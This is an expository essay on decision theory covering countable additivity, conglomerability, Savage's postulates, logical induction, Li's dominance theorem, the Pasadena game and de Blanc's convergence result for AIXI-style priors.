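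Suppose the agent wonders which of two independent lotteries of de Finetti's kind will have the larger winning number. If it learns that the first number is 2, it becomes certain that the second is larger, since only tickets 1 and 2 in the second lottery aren't larger than 2. It would be just as certain if the first number were 2 trillion. So given any value of the first number, the probability that the second is larger is 1. By the same reasoning, given any value of the second number, the probability that the first is larger is 1. The agent can't give both claims probability 1 beforehand, so conglomerability fails in at least one of the two partitions.

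Here each cell has probability 0, so the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. But the same problem arises in the mixed lottery, where each cell has positive probability. The agent starts out 50% sure that the coin selected the ordinary lottery. Suppose it learns that ticket 7 won. That ticket had probability 1/128 of winning in the ordinary lottery and 0 in de Finetti's, so the agent becomes certain that the coin selected the ordinary lottery. Any other winning ticket would have had the same effect. The agent is therefore 50% sure now, but knows that it will be 100% sure once it sees the result.

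A trader can exploit this with two deals. The trader first offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if the coin selected de Finetti's lottery. The agent values the bet at 50 cents and buys it for 49. The trader then reveals the winning ticket, and the agent, which now considers the bet worthless, sells it back for a cent. The agent loses 48 cents whichever ticket wins. The reply about infinite packages does not apply here, because the trader needs only two deals.

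An agent that foresees the second deal could refuse the first, or refuse to look at the ticket. But avoiding information can also cost it money. Suppose the agent already owns the bet and knows it would sell the bet for a cent after seeing which ticket won. It now values the bet at 50 cents, so it would pay up to 49 cents not to find out. An agent that has countably additive probabilities and bounded utility, and expects to update on the evidence in the usual way, never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

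Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proved in 1984 that conglomerability fails, for some event and some countable partition, under every probability that is finitely but not countably additive. Their theorem assumes that the complement of every event and the union of any sequence of events are also events. It also assumes that the agent has probabilities conditional on every possible event, including those with probability 0, and that these probabilities obey the usual multiplication rule.

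They also found how large the failure can be. Any finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive part and a part that, like de Finetti's lottery, has no countably additive component. The weight on the second part is the limit on how far an event's probability can lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities. In the mixed lottery this weight is 1/2, and the agent's jump from 50% to 100% reaches that limit.

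Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld defended finite additivity, partly because countable additivity protects an agent only in countable partitions. Everyone accepts that when a train can arrive at any moment in an hour, each of the uncountably many moments has probability 0 even though the whole hour has probability 1. Conglomerability can also fail in uncountable partitions even if probability is countably additive. Why, then, require conglomerability in countable partitions? Liu reports an unpublished reply by the logician Haim Gaifman, who argues that the analogy between the countable and uncountable cases is useful in set theory but is no guide to personal probabilities, because the mathematical structures behind it have no meaning in a theory of personal decisions.

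An agent that records each observation as a finite string of symbols has only countably many possible observations, so the evidence it can receive always forms a countable partition. Countable additivity then rules out every case in which the agent knows in advance which way the evidence will move its probabilities.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's other defence comes from statistics. Statisticians often express ignorance about an unknown quantity by spreading belief evenly over the whole number line. A probability can be uniform in this way only if it is finitely but not countably additive. On their account, some well-known paradoxes about these "improper" distributions are failures of conglomerability. A statistician can keep the even spread, but has to watch for cases where the present probability conflicts with the conditional ones.

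### Calculating expected utility

Suppose that ticket n in de Finetti's lottery pays 1 − 1/n units of utility. The sum of probability times utility is 0, as it was for the earlier gamble that paid 2 − 1/n, but the definition that uses finite approximations gives 1, which is more than any ticket pays. The agent would also assign a value of 0 to a lottery in which ticket n pays 1/n units, although every ticket pays something.

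Countable additivity makes the ordinary formula work again for every gamble with a list of outcomes and bounded utility. It also lets an agent estimate the expected utility of such a gamble from finitely many outcomes, which is a considerable advantage for any agent that has to calculate. Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the first million outcomes have a total probability of 0.99. An agent that ignores the rest gets the expected utility right to within 0.01, and it can improve the estimate by including more outcomes. In de Finetti's lottery, any finite set of tickets has a total probability of 0, so an agent learns nothing about the expected utility by examining tickets one by one, however many it examines.

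Countable additivity still doesn't guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility. Savage guessed that with countable additivity, little or nothing like his seventh postulate would be needed to cover acts with infinitely many outcomes. Liu explains that this was wrong, because Seidenfeld and Schervish found an agent with countably additive probabilities that satisfies the first six postulates, and even a weakened version of the seventh, but does not rank acts by expected utility. Similarly, the agent from earlier that scored gambles by the limit of 2ⁿpₙ had countably additive probabilities but still had bizarre preferences among infinite gambles.

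### Continuity as an axiom

Another way to obtain countable additivity is to add an axiom about which events the agent considers more likely. In 1964 C. Villegas proposed *monotone continuity*, which concerns a sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, each containing the one before, and the event A that at least one of them happens. If none of the events in the sequence is more likely than some event B, the axiom requires that A is not more likely than B either. It includes a corresponding condition for shrinking sequences.

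De Finetti's lottery violates this. Let Aₙ be the event that the winning number is at most n, and let B be the event that it is a multiple of 1,000. Every Aₙ has probability 0, so none is more likely than B. But A, the event that some ticket wins, is certain, while B has probability 1/1,000.

Villegas proved that if a ranking of events is finely divisible and satisfies monotone continuity, exactly one numerical probability agrees with it, and that probability is countably additive. Savage's first six postulates already make the ranking finely divisible, so Liu can restate monotone continuity as an eighth postulate about bets. Monotone continuity applies directly to comparisons between events, unlike the set continuity condition that Abdellaoui and Wakker use.

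We can show that an agent violates the sure-thing principle by using two pairs of acts. No finite set of comparisons can reveal a violation of monotone continuity, because whatever a finitely additive agent says about finitely many events, some countably additive agent could say the same. The axiom only constrains how the agent's choices extend to infinitely many events. An argument that rationality requires it therefore has to rest on something other than inconsistency among finitely many choices, such as conglomerability.

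Kolmogorov's axiom was a continuity condition. If each event in an infinite sequence contains the next, and no state belongs to all of them, their probabilities must approach zero. He called his restriction to models that satisfy this condition arbitrary, but defended it because it had proved expedient in many kinds of research. One example of its use is the theorem that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses approaches 1/2 with probability 1. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) acknowledge the objection that real experience is always finite, so we might not need results about infinite sequences. They reply that it is usually much easier to prove the infinite result first and then refine it into a finite one.

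Savage preferred to treat countable additivity as "a special hypothesis in certain contexts", partly because it conflicted with his assumption that every set of states is an event. Liu replies that this conflict depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts, and that decision theory does not need the exotic sets that cause it. Savage conceded that his theory could be restated for a smaller class of events. Liu would instead assume countable additivity by default and weaken it where there is a reason to.

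That seems right for an agent that learns from evidence and calculates expected utilities. But the conclusion is weaker than the one betting arguments give for finite additivity. A few simultaneous bets can guarantee a loss for an agent that violates finite additivity, whereas if it violates only countable additivity, a guaranteed loss takes either infinitely many bets or a few bets and a change of mind that the agent could have predicted.

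### Beliefs about logical sentences

An agent can also assign probabilities to sentences in a formal language, including mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that does this by treating the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm updates its prices every day as it receives more theorems. The paper calls it a *logical inductor* because no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

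Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and that these limiting prices give probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. If the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting probability that either is true is the sum of their limiting probabilities. Otherwise a bet that either is true would differ in price from separate bets on each, and a trader could profit day after day by buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive.

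This is finite additivity, the strongest form of additivity we can require for sentences, because a sentence has finite length and cannot list infinitely many alternatives. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) point out in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, in general, additivity for probabilities on sentences is compatible with both positions in the dispute between finite and countable additivity.

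The dispute could return if we treat each *complete theory* as a state. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles every question in the language. The event that a sentence is true is the set of complete theories that contain it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs define a probability over the complete theories consistent with its axioms. Hutter and colleagues explain why this probability is countably additive.

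Suppose infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … each imply a sentence ψ and together cover it, so that every complete theory containing ψ contains one of them. Then asserting ψ and denying every φₙ is inconsistent. A proof of that contradiction has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many of the denials. The sentences denied in the proof therefore cover ψ by themselves, which makes all the others contradictory and gives them probability 0. The sum of the probabilities of the φₙ then has only finitely many non-zero terms, and by finite additivity it equals the probability of ψ. By a standard theorem, the probability extends in exactly one way to every event that can be built from sentences by countable unions and complements.

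We can express de Finetti's lottery by adding a name, w, for the winning number to the language of arithmetic and having the agent give probability 0 to "w = 1", "w = 2" and so on. The countably additive extension must then give probability 1 to the set of complete theories in which w is a number but not 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. These theories are consistent, since any contradiction would have to come from finitely many of the statements "w is not 1", "w is not 2" and so on. In these theories, w is a *nonstandard* number, larger than all the ordinary ones. Countable additivity holds only because the set of states now includes possibilities that the original lottery excluded.

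*Gaifman's condition* excludes them again. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Hutter and colleagues show that under this condition, the probability remains countably additive when we leave out interpretations in which, as with w, some claim holds only of things the language cannot name.

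A logical inductor for standard arithmetic violates Gaifman's condition. If the axioms are consistent, no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them, and the axioms can prove this for each particular number by calculation. The limiting probability that one of the first n numbers encodes such a proof is therefore 0 for every n. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor gives a limiting probability of 0 only to sentences that its axioms refute. The inductor therefore gives a positive limiting probability to the claim that some number encodes such a proof, even though the limiting probability for each particular number is 0.

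This limits what the agent can learn from examples. Hutter and colleagues prove that conditioning on more and more instances of a generalisation makes an agent certain of it in the limit exactly when its initial probability is positive and equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n instances all hold. If the generalisation starts at 0.5 and the probability of the first n instances falls only to 0.8, the agent's confidence can never rise above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. For the consistency of arithmetic, the instances already have probability 1 in the limit, so conditioning on them doesn't change the agent's confidence.

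Adopting Gaifman's condition would remove this obstacle, but Mercier and colleagues show that no computable agent whose beliefs about arithmetic become consistent in the limit can satisfy it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, each instance can be proved by calculation and has probability 1, so Gaifman's condition gives the conjecture itself probability 1. Repeating the argument for more complicated sentences shows that every true sentence of arithmetic must have probability 1 and every false one 0. No algorithm can compute such probabilities or even converge to them, because it could then be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues chose to give up Gaifman's condition.

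## What goes wrong if every conceivable act must be ranked?

Under Savage's universal domain, every set of states is an event and the agent must rank every possible act. Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, calls the combination of a universal domain, expected utility and countable additivity "Not mathematically possible". This holds only in some settings. Where it does, an agent that keeps the universal domain can be indifferent between two acts even though one has a better outcome in every state.

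### Countably many states

Savage's first six postulates imply that any event with positive probability can be split into two events that each have positive probability. A single state can't be split, so its probability must be 0. If there are countably many states, countable additivity would then give the set of all states a probability of 0 instead of 1. An agent that satisfies Savage's postulates over countably many states therefore violates countable additivity, even without the assumption that it considers the states equally likely.

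When there are countably many states, the trouble comes from P6, which requires events to be finely divisible. The universal domain is harmless by itself. Suppose an agent gives state n a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Every set of states then has a countably additive probability, and if utility is bounded, every act has an expected utility. The agent violates P6 because it cannot divide the first state into less likely events. But Savage needed P6 to derive exact probabilities from preferences, and it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to satisfy it. So in this case, Li's claim holds for agents that obey all of Savage's postulates but not for every agent that maximises expected utility.

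### Uncountably many states

Now suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle, and the agent considers arcs of equal length equally likely. Each exact point has probability 0, but the circle has uncountably many points and countable additivity covers only countable collections, so the previous argument doesn't apply. The agent can assign a probability to every arc, and to every set that can be built from arcs using countable unions and complements. Under the universal domain, the agent must also assign a probability to every other set of points.

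In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali described a set that cannot have a probability if probabilities are countably additive and unchanged by rotation. Two points on a circle belong to the same group if the arc between them is a rational fraction of the circle. Choosing one point from each group, which takes the axiom of choice, gives a set V. Rotating V by every rational fraction of a full turn gives countably many copies that never overlap and together cover the circle. An agent that thinks rotating a set never changes its probability must give every copy the same probability, which can only be 0. Countable additivity would then give the whole circle probability 0 instead of 1. The copies of V correspond to the tickets in de Finetti's lottery.

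The agent might keep the usual probabilities for arcs but stop insisting that V and its rotations are equally likely. Whether its probability can then be countably additive depends on assumptions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory. One such assumption is the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. It rules out countable additivity here, by an argument that Stanisław Ulam published in 1930 and that Fremlin (2009), in *Real-valued-measurable cardinals*, gives in a more general form:

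1. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can put the points of the circle in an order in which only countably many points come before any given point. For each point x, make a numbered list of the points before it.
2. For each point y and number n, let A(y, n) be the set of all points x that have y in the nth place on their list. Every point after y has y somewhere on its list. So for a fixed y, the sets A(y, 1), A(y, 2) and so on cover the whole circle except for y and the countably many points before it.
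3. If probability is countably additive, the exceptions have probability 0. At least one of the sets A(y, n) must then have positive probability.
4. There are uncountably many points y but only countably many numbers n, so some n must work for uncountably many y. For that n, the sets A(y, n) are mutually exclusive, because a list has only one nth place. But uncountably many mutually exclusive events cannot all have positive probability. For some k, more than k of them would have a probability above 1/k, and the total would exceed 1.

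This argument uses only one consequence of countable additivity, that a countable union of null events is null. So under the continuum hypothesis, that rule fails for any finely divisible probability defined on all sets of points, and some non-null event splits into countably many null cells. The same holds for larger sets of states. A Savage agent can divide any set of states into equally likely halves, then quarters, then eighths, and so on. This labels each state with an infinite sequence of lefts and rights, and the argument applies to the labels.

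Without the continuum hypothesis, the answer may be different. Fremlin gives Ulam's result that a countably additive probability can cover every set of points and still agree with the lengths of arcs exactly when there is an *atomlessly-measurable cardinal*, one of the two kinds of real-valued-measurable cardinal. This is an infinite size too large to reach by stepping up from one infinite size to the next, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. It also cannot exceed the number of points on a line, so a line would need vastly more points than the continuum hypothesis allows. If the standard axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. Nobody has derived a contradiction from its existence, and Fremlin reports that almost no one is seriously looking for one.

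If such a cardinal exists, an agent with bounded utility can satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates over the universal domain and still have a countably additive probability. Li's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about uncountable sets of states.

Savage made a similar mistake when he cited Ulam as a reason not to require countable additivity. Liu replies that this reason is inconclusive, because Ulam's result excludes a finely divisible, countably additive probability on all sets of real numbers only with a further assumption, such as the continuum hypothesis. He adds that Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that every set of real numbers can have a well-defined length if we weaken the axiom of choice and if a certain large cardinal is consistent with the usual axioms. Liu is right about the logic, but neither option does much to help defend the universal domain. The first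 depends on a cardinal that the standard axioms cannot prove to exist, and the second requires giving up part of the axiom of choice. Neither helps a Savage agent that has only countably many states.

### A better act with the same expected utility

Suppose a non-null event E splits into null cells E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Take any act f that leaves room for improvement, and let g be the same except that its outcome on each Eₙ is better by 1/n units of utility. Then g is better than f in every state in E and equally good elsewhere, so the rule of statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer g to f.

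But g has the same expected utility as f. By finite additivity, the first hundred cells have a total probability of 0, so the improvements there add nothing. The improvement on every other cell is less than 1/100, so the gain in expected utility is less than 1/100. The same reasoning with the first N cells shows that the gain is less than 1/N for every N, so it must be zero. An agent that satisfies Savage's postulates is therefore indifferent between f and g.

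Countable additivity would rule this out. We could sort the states in E by the size of the improvement: more than 1/2, between 1/3 and 1/2, between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. At least one of these countably many events would have positive probability, so g would have a higher expected utility.

The example also needs infinitely many levels of utility. If an agent distinguishes only finitely many, there is a smallest step between two levels, and any improvement throughout E raises expected utility by at least that step times the probability of E. If there are infinitely many levels and utility is bounded, some sequence of levels rises or falls towards a limit, so its steps shrink to zero. Two acts can then follow this sequence one place apart, as when one yields 1/n on Eₙ and the other yields 1/(n + 1). They have the same expected utility even though one is better throughout E.

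Examples of this kind are older than the general result. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, traces them to Adams in 1962 and to Seidenfeld and Schervish in 1983, and gives a version in which the states are the whole numbers, all equally likely. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that a Savage agent can also violate the principle that an act is better than any act it stochastically dominates. Roughly, one act stochastically dominates another if its chance of beating any given outcome is at least as high, and for some outcome higher. In de Finetti's lottery, an act that pays 1/n units if ticket n wins dominates an act that always pays 0 units, because only the first can beat 0 units and it is certain to do so, but a Savage agent is indifferent between them.

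Li and Yang's theorem extends the result from particular examples to every Savage agent, if the outcomes form an interval of real numbers. For countably many states it needs no further assumptions. For uncountably many it assumes the *axiom of constructibility*, under which every set appears at some stage of a process that adds only sets definable from earlier ones. This axiom implies the continuum hypothesis, which is already enough to produce the null cells. The violation is unconditional only for countably many states, although Li writes at one point that it follows "unconditionally for every Savage representation". If there is an atomlessly-measurable cardinal, some Savage agents have countably additive probabilities and never violate statewise dominance.

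*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, states the result more cautiously. If a non-null event splits into null cells, and there are better outcomes whose advantages shrink to zero, then expected utility can rank an act and an improved version of it as equal. The paper concludes that Savage's separation of beliefs from tastes does not by itself imply dominance, so anyone who relies on dominance should say which extra principle provides it.

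### How much harm the indifference can do

Wakker notes that a Savage agent still satisfies two forms of dominance. It never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state, and it always prefers one that is better in every state if both acts have finitely many outcomes. So dominance can fail only through indifference, and only when infinitely many outcomes are involved.

Even so, indifference can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent from de Finetti's lottery owns a claim that pays 1/n units if ticket n wins. It values the claim at 0, so it is willing to give it away. Someone who assigned ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ would value it at about 0.69 units. The agent would also be willing to give away a thousand of these claims. If it did, it would miss out on at least one unit if the winning number were 1,000 or less.

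Wakker describes a similar exchange and concludes that someone can make book against the agent. Li also says, in a separate comment, that a simple Dutch book is available, although the post on the theorem describes the failure as "Not a money pump". These statements are compatible if we distinguish what the agent is willing to do from what it prefers to do. A money pump leaves the agent worse off after a series of trades, at least one of which it strictly prefers to make. Here the agent is willing to give up the claim but has no positive reason to. Any fixed payment in return would remove the guaranteed loss. If the trader offers a hundredth of a unit, for example, the agent comes out ahead whenever the winning number is above 100.

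Stinchcombe calls this "not very much dominance". However small an amount we name, the agent is certain that the better act will be better by less than that. He considers the money pumps against finitely additive agents more serious because they can take a definite sum, as when the trader sold a bet on the mixed lottery for 49 cents and bought it back for one cent.

The result does not refute expected utility either, as Li acknowledges. Other theories have the same problem. For example, one act might pay 1/n if ticket n wins, while another pays 1/(n + 1). The first is better whichever ticket wins. But the second offers the same prizes except the top one, each moved to the previous ticket. The agent's probabilities come from long-run proportions, so shifting a set of tickets by one place does not change its probability. Each set of prizes is therefore equally likely under both acts. Any agent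 with these beliefs that cares only about the probabilities of outcomes must be indifferent between the two acts, whatever its attitude to risk.

For that reason, weakening P2 or P4, which Li lists as a possible repair, may not help. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler's alternative to expected utility still ranks acts by the probabilities of their outcomes. Li says it is unknown whether this alternative is compatible with dominance over a universal domain. The two are incompatible for an agent whose beliefs match de Finetti's lottery.

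Li directs the theorem at an argument in AI alignment that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility because otherwise they would pursue dominated strategies. Elliott Thornley had already objected in 2023 that Savage's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The new theorem shows that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still treat a dominated act as no worse than the act that dominates it. This is a real logical gap in the argument, but a narrow one in practice, since it requires infinitely many levels of utility and a probability that is not countably additive. Li calls the implications for alignment speculative. One is that a system that learns someone's preferences by fitting an expected utility model might fail to recognise a genuine improvement. But a system that stores bounded utilities to a fixed number of digits has only finitely many levels, so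 any such failure would come from rounding rather than from Savage's postulates.

### What the repairs cost

The simplest response is to add statewise dominance as an eighth postulate. But when there are null cells and infinitely many levels of utility, it contradicts the other seven, so the agent has to give up one of them.

Suppose the agent ranks acts by expected utility and uses dominance to break ties. In de Finetti's lottery, let n be the winning number. Act A yields 1/n units, Z yields nothing, and C yields 2/n if n is even and −1/n if n is odd. All three have an expected utility of 0. The agent prefers A to Z because A dominates Z. But C is better than each of the others if n is even and worse if n is odd, so dominance does not break those ties. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and C and between C and Z, yet prefers A to Z, which violates transitivity. It could decline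 to compare C with the others, but then it would no longer rank every act. Or it could give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. A would then be worth slightly more than Z. This violates P6, because any finite division of the states includes an event so probable that changing the outcome there could outweigh A's tiny advantage.

Restricting outcomes to finitely many levels of utility also works, and it lets the agent keep the universal domain and all of Savage's postulates. The agent might round every utility to the nearest thousandth. But then many real improvements would add no utility, while others of the same size would add a whole thousandth because they happened to cross a rounding boundary.

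Stinchcombe repairs this by enlarging the set of states. In de Finetti's lottery, the winning number in each new state is larger than the number on any ticket, like the nonstandard numbers that appear when we express the lottery in a formal language. Each original event corresponds to an event in the larger set with the same probability, and the new probability is countably additive. There must be many new states, some "even" and some "odd", so that the agent can still make all its original bets. If the only new state were "infinity", all the probability would fall on that one indivisible state.

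An act that pays 1/n on ticket n pays 0 in the new states, because its prizes shrink towards 0. Since those states have all the probability, the act is better than a sure 0 only on a null event, and the agent is right to be indifferent. The money pumps also disappear, because half of the probability in the mixed lottery belongs to new states, and a trader who promises to reveal which numbered ticket won is ignoring that half.

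This shows where the missing probability went, but the agent is now certain that no numbered ticket will win, whereas de Finetti's lottery was supposed to have a numbered winner. De Finetti objected that similar proposals assign the missing probability to "fictitious entities". Stinchcombe replies that we should think of the new states as real but initially unobserved. That could be true of a physical quantity if the agent's model left out some of its values, but it is much less convincing for a lottery whose rules specify all the tickets. The repair also doesn't save the universal domain, because the agent can't assign a probability to some sets of new states.

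The usual repair is to require countable additivity and restrict the agent to *measurable* acts. The agent starts with a class of events closed under complements and countable unions, such as the sets built from arcs of the circle. It then ranks an act only if, for every outcome, the set of states where the act does at least that well belongs to the class. The restriction is mild in one respect. Stinchcombe points out that changing a measurable act's outcome in any single state leaves the act measurable. The same is true of changes in countably many states at once. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, derive probabilities and utilities without requiring the class to be closed under countable unions. They argue that their system serves every real purpose of Savage's theory and assumes a more realistic idealised agent.

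Li thinks the universal domain is worth keeping, especially in theories about artificial general intelligence, because a general agent should by definition be able to evaluate every act. Liu would disagree, since he holds that an idealised agent should have only abilities we can make sense of. We understand what it would mean to draw every logical consequence of a belief, even though nobody can do it, but we have no comparable idea of what it would mean to consider a bet on a set like V. Such sets also lead to the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which someone divides a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size.

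For uncountable sets of states, Liu has the better argument. Nobody can offer an agent a bet on V without a way to say which points belong to it, and the axiom of choice doesn't provide one. An agent that can evaluate every option anyone could describe to it is general enough. But this argument doesn't apply to de Finetti's lottery, because the act that pays 1/n if ticket n wins is easy to understand. There the agent can keep every act and still have countable additivity, as long as it gives up P6 and the belief that all the tickets are equally likely.

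## For which infinite gambles is expected utility defined?

If probability is countably additive, an agent with bounded utility can't be indifferent between an act and one that is better in every state. If utility is unbounded, such indifference is possible, because some gambles have infinite expected utility and others have undefined expected utility.

The agent can sort gambles by adding up gains and losses separately. Let G be the sum of probability times utility over outcomes with positive utility. Let L be the same sum over outcomes with negative utility, ignoring the minus signs. Neither sum contains a negative term, so each either approaches a finite number or grows without limit, whatever the order of the terms.

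### Finite, infinite and undefined expectations

If G and L are both finite, the gamble is *integrable* and its expected utility is G − L. For example, a gamble that pays 2ⁿ units with probability 3/4ⁿ has the same prizes as the St Petersburg gamble, but their probabilities fall faster. Its expected utility is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 3. The agent can estimate this from the first ten prizes alone, since the rest add less than 0.003.

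If G is infinite and L is finite, as in the St Petersburg gamble, the expected utility is plus infinity. If L is infinite and G is finite, it is minus infinity. Goodsell compares the St Petersburg gamble with a sweetened version that pays one extra unit whatever happens. The sweetened version is clearly better, but both have infinite expected utility. So does a gamble that gives the agent a half chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble and nothing otherwise. An agent that went by expected utility alone would be indifferent between all three.

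If G and L are both infinite, G − L has no value. The best-known example is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and gains alternate with losses:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff in units | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
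| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

If we add the products in the order of the tosses, the total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But we could also take two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Every product still appears exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss right after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the total is now about 0.35.

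We can get any total we like by adding the products in a different order. To get 2, we start with the first eight gains, which add up to 2.02. The first loss brings the total down to 1.52. We then add gains until the total passes 2 again, subtract the next loss, and repeat. We never run out of gains or losses, because each kind adds up to infinity by itself, and the total settles on 2 because the products shrink towards zero.

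Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the order of the tosses is the right one, and it is hard to see what would make that order special. A spinner with one arc for each prize could offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, and we could arrange its arcs in any order.

Some gambles have no total even when their terms are added in the obvious order. In Goodsell's alternating St Petersburg gamble, the agent loses 2 units if the first heads comes on toss 1, gains 4 if it comes on toss 2, loses 8 if it comes on toss 3, gains 16 if it comes on toss 4, and so on. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the running total keeps switching between −1 and 0.

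The standard axioms don't settle how to value such gambles. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports Terrence Fine's result that an agent can give the Pasadena and St Petersburg games any finite values without violating the axioms. The agent could even value the Pasadena game above the St Petersburg game.

### Ranking only integrable gambles

Since the trouble comes from gambles that aren't integrable, an agent might keep its unbounded utility and rank only the integrable ones. If the agent mixes finitely many integrable gambles, the G of the mixture is a weighted average of their Gs, and likewise for L, so the mixture is integrable too. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require only finite mixtures, so they apply within this class, and they no longer conflict with unbounded utility because the class excludes the St Petersburg gamble. Wakker's theorem provides a similar foundation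 in Savage's setting.

Learning doesn't take the agent out of the class either. If it learns that an event of probability 1/1,000 has happened, no outcome becomes more than 1,000 times as probable as before, so G and L become at most 1,000 times as large. Suppose an agent gives a prize of 2ⁿ units probability 2/3ⁿ for every n. To face the St Petersburg gamble, it would have to change these probabilities to 1/2ⁿ, which means multiplying them by (3/2)ⁿ/2. That factor grows without bound as n increases, so learning that an event of positive probability has happened could not produce the change.

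A countable mixture of integrable gambles, unlike a finite one, may not be integrable. Suppose the agent receives a sure payoff of 2ᵏ units with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each sure payoff is integrable, but the mixture is the St Petersburg gamble, whose expectation is infinite. So the agent must leave some lotteries unranked even though it can rank the options in them.

The agent also can't stay inside the class just by having probabilities that shrink quickly. In the gamble with probabilities 3/4ⁿ, replacing each prize of 2ⁿ units with one of 4ⁿ would make every term 3 and the sum infinite. If utility is unbounded, some sequence of prizes grows fast enough to make the sum infinite however fast the probabilities shrink, so the agent must also limit which acts it ranks.

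Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg offer as bogus because he thought the world limits how large a prize can be. Goodsell replies that the expected utility can be infinite even if nobody can guarantee the prizes. It depends on how quickly the probability of receiving a prize falls as the prize grows. If the chance that the prize of 2ⁿ units is genuine is 1/n², the terms of the expected utility sum are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total is about 1.64. If the chance is 1/n, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total is infinite. Jeffrey gives no reason to expect the faster decline.

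Goodsell adds that the number of happy lives is a physical quantity, like the mass of gold in the universe. If we could conclude from decision theory that the expected number of happy lives is finite, we could apparently conclude the same about the mass of gold. He finds it "rather optimistic" to draw conclusions about physics this way.

Martin Smith and Frank Hong have instead proposed a limit based on what the agent knows. In their view, whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and the agent always knows some upper and lower bounds on the utility its options could produce. It might know that a fair coin won't land tails 100 times in a row, and so give every St Petersburg prize above 2¹⁰⁰ units probability 0. Goodsell rejects both premises. The proposal also has the strange consequence that if the agent gives 99 tails in a row the usual tiny probability but gives 100 tails in a row none,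 it must be certain that 99 tails would be followed by heads.

### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

An agent that knows little about its environment can't assume that the probabilities fall fast enough. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that they don't for one very general kind of prior (the probabilities an agent starts with). The result is relevant to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a program could produce and favours the simpler ones.

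De Blanc makes the following assumptions:

- The environment is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input and observes the output, and it has tried finitely many inputs so far.
- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the outputs it has seen. (A function is computable if some program calculates it and halts on every input.) It may consider other functions as well.
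- Some computable rule gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each of these computable functions, based on the number of a program that calculates it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- Utility depends only on the output. Its absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of some computable function that is itself unbounded.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof finds hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

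1. Number all possible programs and pick an untried input. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for this input, ignoring programs that never halt.
2. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. If it did so only finitely often, we could add a constant to get a computable function F that was always larger than B. But a program can make use of its own number, so there is a program, number m, that outputs F(m). Then B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction.
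3. Take the program that produces B(n) and convert it into a hypothesis about the environment. The new program repeats the known outputs for the inputs already tried. For any other input, it calculates B(n) by running the old program, and then searches for an output whose utility is at least that large in absolute value.
4. Since the conversion is mechanical, the rule for lower bounds gives a computable limit on how improbable the new hypothesis can be. By step 2, B(n) outgrows that limit infinitely often. Each time it does, the probability of the hypothesis times its utility is at least 1 in absolute value.

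A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

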